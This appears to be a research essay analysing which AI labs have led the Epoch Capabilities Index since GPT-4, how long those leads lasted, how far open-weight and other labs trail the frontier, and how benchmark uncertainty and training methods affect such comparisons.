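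These forecasts count from April 7, so they predict the catch-up time, which is the time from one lab's release of a capability to a rival's release of an equal one. Kimi K3 appeared more than three months later, on July 16. Counted from that date, Moonshot's trend reaches the target in 5.3 months and the overall Chinese trend reaches it in 7.7. Much of the apparent difference between "five months behind" and "eight or nine months behind" therefore comes from the starting date.

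A leap by the leader lengthens the forward-looking gap but doesn't change the backward-looking one. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap depends only on when the frontier passed 155.53, so Mythos Preview had no effect on it. If Mythos Preview had scored 170, that gap would have been the same, but the forward-looking gap would have been much longer. A lab that follows only the backward-looking gap can miss when a competitor increases its lead.

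scaling01 thinks that all these figures understate the US advantage. They ignore the cost of running each model and how many words of reasoning it needs. They also start from release dates, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the US could hide another month.

### Why small leads are uncertain

In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, with a confidence interval from 158.43 to 170.30, and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, with an interval from 158.16 to 169.22. According to scaling01's fit, OpenAI's models had been gaining 14.3 points a year. At that rate, the 0.29-point difference between the two models equals about a week of progress, and each interval spans nine to ten months of progress.

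Both intervals extend much further above the score than below it, probably because the best models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, so the data barely limit how much stronger they could be. Some of this error probably affects both models in the same way, which would make the difference between them more certain than either score. A difference of 0.29 points can still fairly be called a tie. Epoch AI nevertheless counts any higher score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

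Scores also move after publication, because each new model or benchmark changes the joint fit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, 2026, Epoch AI had them at 169 and 166. Astra's score had risen 3 points, or about two and a half months' worth of progress, without a new release, but its lead over Fable 5.1 had grown by only one point. Comparing Astra's newer score with Fable 5.1's older one would give a lead of 5 points, while comparing Astra's older score with Fable 5.1's newer one would give no lead. Using two scores from the same edition of the index avoids most of this problem.

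A general score can also hide which lab leads in a particular field. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for some fields on the same scale as the general score, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Lee reported a record mathematics score of 170 for OpenAI's Astra, and OpenAI was also ahead overall. In software engineering, however, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164.

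The choice of which version of a model to count can also change which lab leads. OpenAI led narrowly on the ECI with GPT-5.5 Pro, but the standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.63, more than 2 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.5 at 55, a clear lead for Anthropic.

The software that connects a model to a test can matter even more. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark had recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard setup and 99.9% with an alternative one. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

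Labs can also train their models toward well-known tests, which raises scores without an equal gain in general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the published gap between open-weight and other models is smaller than the real one. A lab can publish only its best results. Epoch AI limits the effect of this on its data by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards that report both good and bad results.

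Safeguards can distort scores in the other direction, making a cautious lab look weaker than it is on some tests, which matters for any comparison between leads and caution. GDPx, a benchmark described by Kan and colleagues, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Both models have safety filters that block some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, and a blocked task scores zero. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because the other two labs' models refuse more often. They also publish a ranking without those three fields and consider either ranking defensible. Artificial Analysis, whose index has a different mix of tasks, reports that blocked questions have no material effect on its scores.

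### Which measure suits which question

The ECI is the best of these measures for the history of leads since GPT-4, because it keeps old and new models on one scale. A lead of a point or two is too small to identify the leader with confidence. The Artificial Analysis index, which uses current tests under equal conditions, is more useful for choosing a model for office work or programming today, and Arena is more useful to a company that wants to know what the public likes.

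None of these rankings shows whether a lead matters for a particular job. METR's time horizons come closer to showing this, at least for software, and direct trials come closer still. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

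A lab deciding whether it has time for two more months of testing needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long a rival will take to catch up. Outsiders can measure only the backward-looking gap with any precision, but it is a reasonable substitute when both labs are improving at similar rates. A test of the race models should use the scores that were public when the lab made its decision, even if Epoch AI later revised them.

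## How long has each leader stayed ahead since GPT-4?

GPT-4 led the ECI for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even four months. Labs have stayed ahead for longer than models have, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. The company held first place for about four-fifths of the time between GPT-4's release and December 2025.

### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

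Epoch AI's full table of ECI scores runs to December 17, 2025. Thirteen models in it, starting with GPT-4, beat every earlier score. The last column compares each with the best model any other lab had released by then.

| Release | Leader | Lab | ECI | Days in first place | Points ahead of next lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.8 | 352 | 16.8 |
| Feb 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.6 | 40 | 0.8 |
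| Apr 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.3 | 34 | 0.7 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.3 | 11 | 1.8 |
| May 24, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 132.3 | 111 | 4.0 |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.4 | 96 | 4.1 |
| Dec 17, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.3 | 98 | 8.2 |
| Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.0 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 | 55 | 2.7 |
| Jun 10, 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 148.8 | 58 | 4.7 |
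| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 | 2.6 |
| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 | still first on Dec 17 | 3.7 |

Epoch AI's table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to April 9. This section uses March 25, which follows from the 98-day lead listed for o1 in Epoch AI's July 2026 study.

GPT-4 stayed more than four points ahead of every rival in the table until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Anthropic did not close the gap gradually. Claude 2 was 6.6 points behind in July 2023, and Claude 2.1 scored slightly lower than Claude 2 that November.

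The figure of 352 days for GPT-4's time in first place is uncertain, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.8 points and GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 4 points below the original. The first model to beat the original by a wide margin was Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than 14 months after GPT-4's release.

Revisions have also changed the order of leaders. In this table, Gemini 1.5 Pro led for 111 days, longer than o1, but Epoch AI's July 2026 study ranks o1's lead as the second longest, after GPT-4's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on June 20, 2024, probably explains the difference. It scores 2.3 points less than Gemini 1.5 Pro here, but the news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had once led the index. If later editions put it ahead from its release, Gemini 1.5 Pro led for 27 days and Claude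 3.5 Sonnet for the other 84.

### Leaders in 2026

OpenAI had regained first place by February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.4 Pro followed on March 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23.

In June, the lead changed hands and then changed back without a new release. ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI first put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on top with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. By Epoch AI's study of July 2, GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead again. Its score had been rising gradually as Epoch AI refitted the index; Tech Jacks Solutions, an AI news site, had recorded it at 159 in late April. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method for the index in 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, which are necessary when scores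 are this close.

Other rankings differed from the ECI that summer. Fable 5 had a clear lead on the Artificial Analysis index, although by June 16 customers could not use it. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the same index with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The newsletter Smol AI noted that Opus 5 scored 159 on the ECI to Fable 5's 161, so Opus 5 never led that index.

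By early July, the ECI's top place had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus, as The Decoder reported, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Later scores allow a rough update:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in mid-July, scored 162. This probably put it just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and seems to have come out before OpenAI's next large model.
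- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was out by the end of September, took the lead with 166. Lee gives all three of these scores.
- Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on November 9.

That makes about 21 changes by early December 2026, or about 23 if two ties count as changes. Claude Opus 5.5 tied GPT-6 Astra for first place in October, when Epoch AI scored both at 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 in November.

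The average length of a lead has not changed much since July. If Sol, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in turn between mid-July and November 9, their leads averaged about five and a half weeks. If Fable 5.1 came out after GPT-6 Astra and never led, the other two models' leads averaged about eight weeks.

### Time at the top by lab

The top model changed twelve times in the December 2025 table. Seven of those changes were from one lab to another, and in the other five OpenAI replaced its own model. After GPT-4, the median completed stay at the top was 55 days for a model and 78 days for a lab, counting a lab's consecutive leading models as one stay.

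OpenAI held two especially long runs: 194 days with o1-mini and o1, and 216 days with the four models from o3 to GPT-5 Pro.

From GPT-4's release to December 17, 2025, the three labs' shares were as follows.

| Lab | Days in first place | Share | Share since Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 807 | 80% | 69% |
| Google DeepMind | 162 | 16% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 4% | 6% |

Counting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84 days as a lead would lower Google's overall share to 8% and raise Anthropic's to 12%, but leave OpenAI's at 80%. OpenAI's share is therefore much more certain than the order of the other two.

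Release dates for some 2026 leaders are missing, so a full calculation for that year isn't possible, but a minimum for OpenAI is. OpenAI led from March 5 until at least July 2, and adding only those days would bring its share of the period from GPT-4 to November 9, 2026 to about 69%. Crediting Anthropic with the lead from Fable 5's release on June 9 would lower that to 68%. Anthropic's share has certainly grown since the summer, but by an unknown amount.

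Including 2026, the lead has passed from one lab to another about a dozen times. Google and Anthropic have mostly held it for short periods, and OpenAI has taken it from them nearly every time.

### Distance from the trend

Time at the top doesn't measure how far behind the other labs are. A calculation from early 2026 partly measures this by comparing each lab's best score with a straight line through the frontier's scores since April 2024, which rises by about 1.25 points a month. A lab's distance from the trend is the time between the present and the date when the line reaches that lab's best score.

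| Lab | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (Dec 2024) | 5.7 months behind (Sep 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months behind (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind (Feb 2025) | 7.1 months behind (Feb 2025) |

Google had its best and worst positions in the same month, and so did Anthropic, because a lab's distance behind the leader grows until its next release. Google was at its worst just before it released Gemini 1.5 Pro and at its best just after. The same happened to Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The worst figures therefore depend heavily on how long a lab waited between releases. All three labs have at some point been five to seven months behind.

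A lab can also be well ahead of its rivals without being far ahead of the line. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it led OpenAI by 3.7 points, or nearly three months of progress. But Google was furthest ahead of the line in May 2024, by 0.6 months. Its lead over OpenAI in late 2025 was larger because its rivals were below the line. The calculation also starts too late to include Anthropic's lead with Claude 3 Opus.

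The trend line in the calculation doesn't match the figures in the table. The calculation matches a score of 137.5 to February 2025, so at 1.25 points a month the line would reach 150 in December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August, which would put OpenAI about four months ahead, but the table gives a lead of at most 1.6 months. The table's figures must come from a different line, so they are better treated as a rough range than as exact distances.

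### Google's fall and return in 2026

The calculation ended before the largest swing of the year. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and on April 24 it scored 157 on the ECI, one point behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*. For the next seven months Google released only Flash models, which rank below its flagships. *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a series of these releases, from Flash 3.5 to 3.8, while users waited for a new flagship.

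The last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out in early September. Epoch AI gave it 157, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in the spring. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in the same edition of the index. By the end of September, Google was 12 points behind, or about ten months of progress at 14 points a year.

Gemini 4 Argon closed most of that gap at once. Google released it to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. It scored 166, which left Google 3 points, or less than three months, behind.

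The recovery was more complete on some tests than on others. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four weeks later, on a new version of the index with different tests, the model was seven points behind.

On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new version of the index with a score of 59, one point above Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon was first on four of the nine tests but behind on coding and office work. Google initially offered it only to selected users. According to 凤凰网, these were a small number of people defending computer systems, and Google gave no date for wider access. A ranking of publicly available models would therefore have kept Opus 5.5 in first place that day.

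Carbon's lead lasted 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2. On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon to the public, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that the model scored 61, two points more than Carbon had at launch, but ranked third.

Google's summer gap may partly reflect what it chose to release. The size of the jump to Argon suggests Google had been working on a stronger model for some time, though nobody outside the company could have been sure of that in August.

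### A five-point lead that lasted eight days

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave it an ECI score of 174, 5 points above the previous best of 169. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point lead is equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

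On November 17, eight days after the release, Hong described Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI, with roughly equal scores.

The "four months" is how long the frontier usually takes to rise by 5 points. It doesn't predict how long OpenAI needed to catch up, because by November 9 OpenAI had already been working on its next model for weeks or months and wasn't starting from the level of its last release. Measured by the time since it last held first place, OpenAI was barely behind, since GPT-6 Astra shared first place until the day before Fable 5.2 came out.

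Release dates alone can produce a lead like this. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two labs in the earlier example, always have equally good internal models, which improve by 14 points a year. Each lab releases its latest model every four months, but Birch releases eight days after Alder.

1. When Alder releases a model, Birch's latest public model is almost four months old. Alder leads by 4.4 points.
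2. Eight days later, Birch releases its own model, which includes eight more days of progress. Birch now leads by 0.3 points.
3. Neither lab releases anything for almost four months, so Birch stays in first place all that time.

Alder has a large lead for a very short time and Birch has a tiny lead for months, but neither lab is ever ahead in what it can build.

This explains only part of what happened in November. GPT-6 Astra was out by September 30, and at the usual rate OpenAI would have gained 2 or 3 points between that release and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gained about 5. Both labs therefore improved faster than the trend, and they released their improved models within eight days of each other.

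Some tests showed a leader rather than a tie. Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on November 18. Later that month, Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had a clear lead on the GDPx benchmark. The "eight days" applies to general capability as measured by the ECI.

An earlier case followed a similar course more slowly. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was 8.2 points ahead of the next lab, equivalent to more than six months of progress. Sixty-nine days later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within 0.7 points. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stayed first for seven months, although its lead was never more than 4.7 points and once fell to 1.3.

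This matters for the race models, in which a lab can use the time its lead gives it to work on safety. A lead in points is a poor guide to how much time a lab has, at least when its rival's next model is nearly ready. If Anthropic had assumed its 5-point lead gave it four months and planned its next round of tests accordingly, it would have been wrong within days.

### Has competition tightened?

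The fall in lead length from 352 days to about seven weeks is weaker evidence of fiercer competition than it looks, because at least three other things contributed to it.

GPT-4 was far ahead of everything else when it came out. In July 2023 it still led Claude 2 by 6.6 points, or almost ten months of progress at the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period before April 2024. Comparisons of later models with GPT-4 therefore use the most exceptional case in the record as their baseline.

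Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. If rivals improve at that rate, a lead of a given number of points now lasts about half as long, which would shorten GPT-4's 352 days to about 190. This adjustment is probably too large, since the frontier rose slowly before April 2024 partly because nobody beat GPT-4 for so long. But even 190 days is far longer than seven weeks, so faster progress explains only part of the drop.

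Labs are also releasing more models. Epoch AI's table has 5 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dated 2023, 22 dated 2024 and 35 dated 2025. Some of the increase may reflect Epoch AI's fuller coverage of recent models, but the labs' own schedules also suggest more frequent releases. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. As with Alder's monthly updates, more releases shorten the typical stay at the top.

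The lead over the next lab is a better test, since a lab can't shrink it by replacing its own model. The median lead at release was 2.9 points for the six leaders of 2024 and 2.8 for the six leaders of 2025. Labs' time in front didn't get shorter either. The three stays in first place that began between February and May 2024 lasted 40, 45 and 111 days, and the next three lasted 194, 22 and 216. There are too few cases to rule out a modest change, but they provide no evidence that leads kept shrinking after GPT-4.

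The best evidence for tighter competition comes from 2026. OpenAI's lead over the next lab was about 2 points in late April and almost nothing in June, and the top two labs were level again in October and November. But a new leader can still make a large jump, as Fable 5.2 did with a gain of 5 points, the largest since o1.

Competition has clearly tightened only once, in early 2024, when other labs caught up with GPT-4. Since then, the gap between the first and last of the three labs has widened and narrowed, mostly depending on who had released a large model most recently. At the end of 2024, their best models were 10 points apart, with OpenAI first and Google last. A year later the gap was 4 points, with Google first and Anthropic last. It was 12 points in late September 2026, just before Argon, and 3 points by October 23.

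## How far behind are labs outside the leading group?

Labs outside the top three have come within a month or two of the frontier, but most then fell back. Estimates of the typical gap range from three to seven months. In February 2026, Meta and the French lab Mistral were each more than 17 months behind.

### Close once, then far behind

The early 2026 calculation that compared the top three labs with the frontier's trend line also covers five other labs, and its figures for them are just as rough.

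| Lab | Closest to the trend | Farthest behind |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.0 months (Jul 2025) | 11.5 months (Apr 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (Jan 2025) | 11.9 months (Dec 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months (Jul 2025) | 10.0 months (Apr 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (Jul 2024) | 17.8 months (Feb 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 months (Jul 2024) | 19.5 months (Feb 2026) |

At its best, xAI was slightly closer to the trend than Anthropic ever was. The two groups differ more in how far behind they fell. In this calculation, none of the top three was ever more than 7.2 months behind, while each of these five labs was at least ten months behind at some point.

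DeepSeek came close to the frontier and then fell back. In January 2025 its R1 model scored 139.3 on the ECI, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's table. Gemini 3 Pro was then more than 9 points ahead, and the best models had passed DeepSeek's score about eight months earlier.

xAI's worst figure is partly a matter of dates. The lab announced Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, but Epoch AI's table counts it from April 9, when developers got access. Three months later, Grok 4 came within 1.4 points of first place. xAI is now called SpaceXAI, and its Grok 4.5 was 6 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026.

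Meta and Mistral were furthest behind in the last month of the calculation, so they were still losing ground. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored more than ten months earlier. Meta then released no new model for a year.

Mistral is still well behind the leading lab. A gallery of models kept by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 points on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index on November 2, 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59. This gap is hard to convert into months because few older models have scores on the new version.

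### Meta's return

With one release, Meta went from more than 19 months behind the leader to between two and four, narrowing the gap faster than it had grown. Meta released the model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and it was the company's first without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In Epoch AI's May table, it scores 155.1 on the ECI, 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader when Muse Spark was released. The two-to-four-month estimate comes from the release dates of the models it falls between: it scores higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, and slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5.

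Meta then narrowed the gap further on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, it was 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). In August, it was 7 points behind the leader (OODA Loop, *Muse Spark 1.2*). On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. The Full model scored 56, 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 above GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026).

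That comparison probably makes Meta look closer to the frontier than it is. Only subscribers to Muse Code, its programming product, could use the Full model at launch. In November, the standard Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new version of Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The two comparisons involve different models, tests and leaders, so they don't show that Meta fell further behind in those weeks, but they leave its distance from the frontier very uncertain.

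Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work to 14 months before the October release. Muse Spark came out about eight months into that overhaul. A company with Meta's money and chips can evidently recover from being a year and a half behind in less than a year, although only Meta has done so.

### How Epoch AI estimates the gap

Epoch AI has published several estimates for groups of labs, and they differ partly because the methods differ.

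| Comparison | Period | Average or current gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimated how far behind Chinese models were by averaging the backward-looking gap over every day of the period, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

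DeepSeek's R1 was only 1.8 months behind the trend line, so the minimum of four months seems too high for it. But R1's lag depends on which model it is compared with. It scored between two OpenAI models, o1-mini, which was then 4.3 months old, and o1, which was one month old.

In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only three months behind on average, or about 7 ECI points. This is strange given the seven-month gap for Chinese models, since nearly all the leading ones are open-weight. The difference is probably due in part to the American models in the open-weight group, such as Meta's Llama series, and in part to the rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

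*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) shows how much the measured gap depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew random samples from all the benchmark scores and recalculated every model's ECI from each sample. When they counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the samples, the gap averaged four months. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the gap averaged six months.

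The average score difference was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier usually takes about six months to rise by 8 points, which fits the stricter count better. Edwards and Emberson point out that closed labs don't always release their best models, so the true gap was probably larger.

The rise from three months to four is small compared with the effect of the rule, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

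### A longer gap in cybersecurity

In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter gap that summer with its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months before on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most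 of 2025.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 had still not matched either model on Epoch AI's index six months later.

The institute is interested in this gap because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor users and block some requests. Once an open-weight model has it, anyone can download a copy and remove the safeguards. A leading lab that restricts access to a model therefore gains a few months of protection, depending on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

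### Did the gap close on December 3, 2026?

In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) measured how far the best open-weight model was behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin, who works at the AI company Doubleword, doubted this result and repeated the analysis on 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. Across these, the average gap had stayed just under five months throughout. The gap on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

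The average isn't decisive either, because four of the 18 measures are composite indices that overlap with the rest, and several others are old tests on which the best models score close to the maximum. If open-weight models stay half a point below the record on such a test, their measured lag grows by a month every month, even though the difference no longer matters.

The gap had not closed by December 3. That day, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Two days earlier, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) had reported that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, estimated the gap at two to five months.

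Some evidence does suggest that the gap is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 ECI points on September 1, down from Edwards and Emberson's average of 8. Using METR's time horizons, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind but improving faster, with the length of task they could handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for frontier models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle", and GPT-6 Astra raised the frontier again within weeks.

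Public tests may also make open-weight models look closer than they are. One comparison found a gap almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running open-weight models badly. But the trends were similar on both kinds of test, so public scores may show changes in the gap more reliably than its size.

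### Why each benchmark belongs to an era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue against looking for a single trend, because every benchmark belongs to an era. People design a test to separate the models of their time and lose interest once it saturates. A test from 2023 is therefore little help in measuring the gap in 2026, and a test from 2026 is too hard to separate the models of 2023.

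One account divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, one lab finds something new and jumps ahead. The gap then closes as the others work out how it did so and catch up, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

To measure this, they chose benchmarks typical of each era and ran most of the tests themselves. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They found that in each new era, open-weight models matched the first closed model in about half the time it had taken in the previous era.

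That pattern rests on only two halvings across three eras, and it depends on which models and tests the researchers chose. Catch-up time is also the time a follower needs to reach a fixed target, the model that opened the era. By then the leader has usually released better models, so catch-up times can halve while the follower stays just as far behind the current frontier.

The argument does help explain Dborin's conflicting results. Open-weight models gained the most in coding, which is typical of the current era. An index that weights coding heavily will show the gap closing until labs find a new kind of task to compete on.

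A model can do well on the tests of its time without being useful. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, although it came close to the frontier in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### How stable is the leading group?

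First place on the ECI has changed often, but always among the same three labs. Other labs have matched the leaders' recent models several times, but haven't followed up quickly enough to take the lead.

But the leading group is less secure than this record implies, since Google could easily have counted as an outsider in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 third on its index in July, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. In August, Meta and SpaceXAI were tied for third among US labs, so Google was fifth at best. Google's ten-month lag on the ECI that September was as long as Alibaba's longest, but Google recovered within weeks, while Mistral has not recovered in more than two years.

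A lab outside the leading group has held second place on the ECI too. xAI, which has never held first place, was OpenAI's closest rival for more than four months, from the release of Grok 4 in July 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November. At its release, GPT-5 was 2.6 points ahead of xAI and 3.8 ahead of Google. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, xAI was therefore the rival that mattered most to OpenAI for part of 2025.

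## Do leads come from new methods or from more computing power?

New training methods explain the leads of 2024 and 2025 better than computing power does. A lab needs a great deal of compute to compete at the frontier, but some of the models trained with the most compute never took first place. It is hard to measure precisely how much each cause contributed, because new methods take compute to find and often help a lab more if it has more compute.

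The source of a lead also matters for safety. Work by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that close races are more dangerous when labs scale up known methods.

### Two kinds of advance

A scaling advance is a gain from using more compute, data or parameters with known methods, as when a lab trains a larger model with last year's methods. A paradigm innovation is a gain from a new kind of method. The clearest recent example is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. This training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

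Researchers compare new methods with added computing power by estimating how much extra compute would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* did this for o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. The researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used in training. Estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times as much compute, with about half the gain coming from the training and half from letting the model think longer when it answers.

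That gain from method depended on earlier scaling, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward.

The gains also grew as labs put more compute into the new method. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1 and found that more of it helped considerably. Labs then quickly increased the compute for this stage, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Reasoning training was a new method in o1, but much of the improvement in later reasoning models came from more compute.

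### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from method for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By "secret sauce" they mean techniques that let one developer get more out of the same compute than others can. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Their equation is:

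ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

- **y** is the model's score as a fraction. The left side converts it to log-odds, a scale without a maximum, on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2.
- **β₀** is a constant that sets the starting level.
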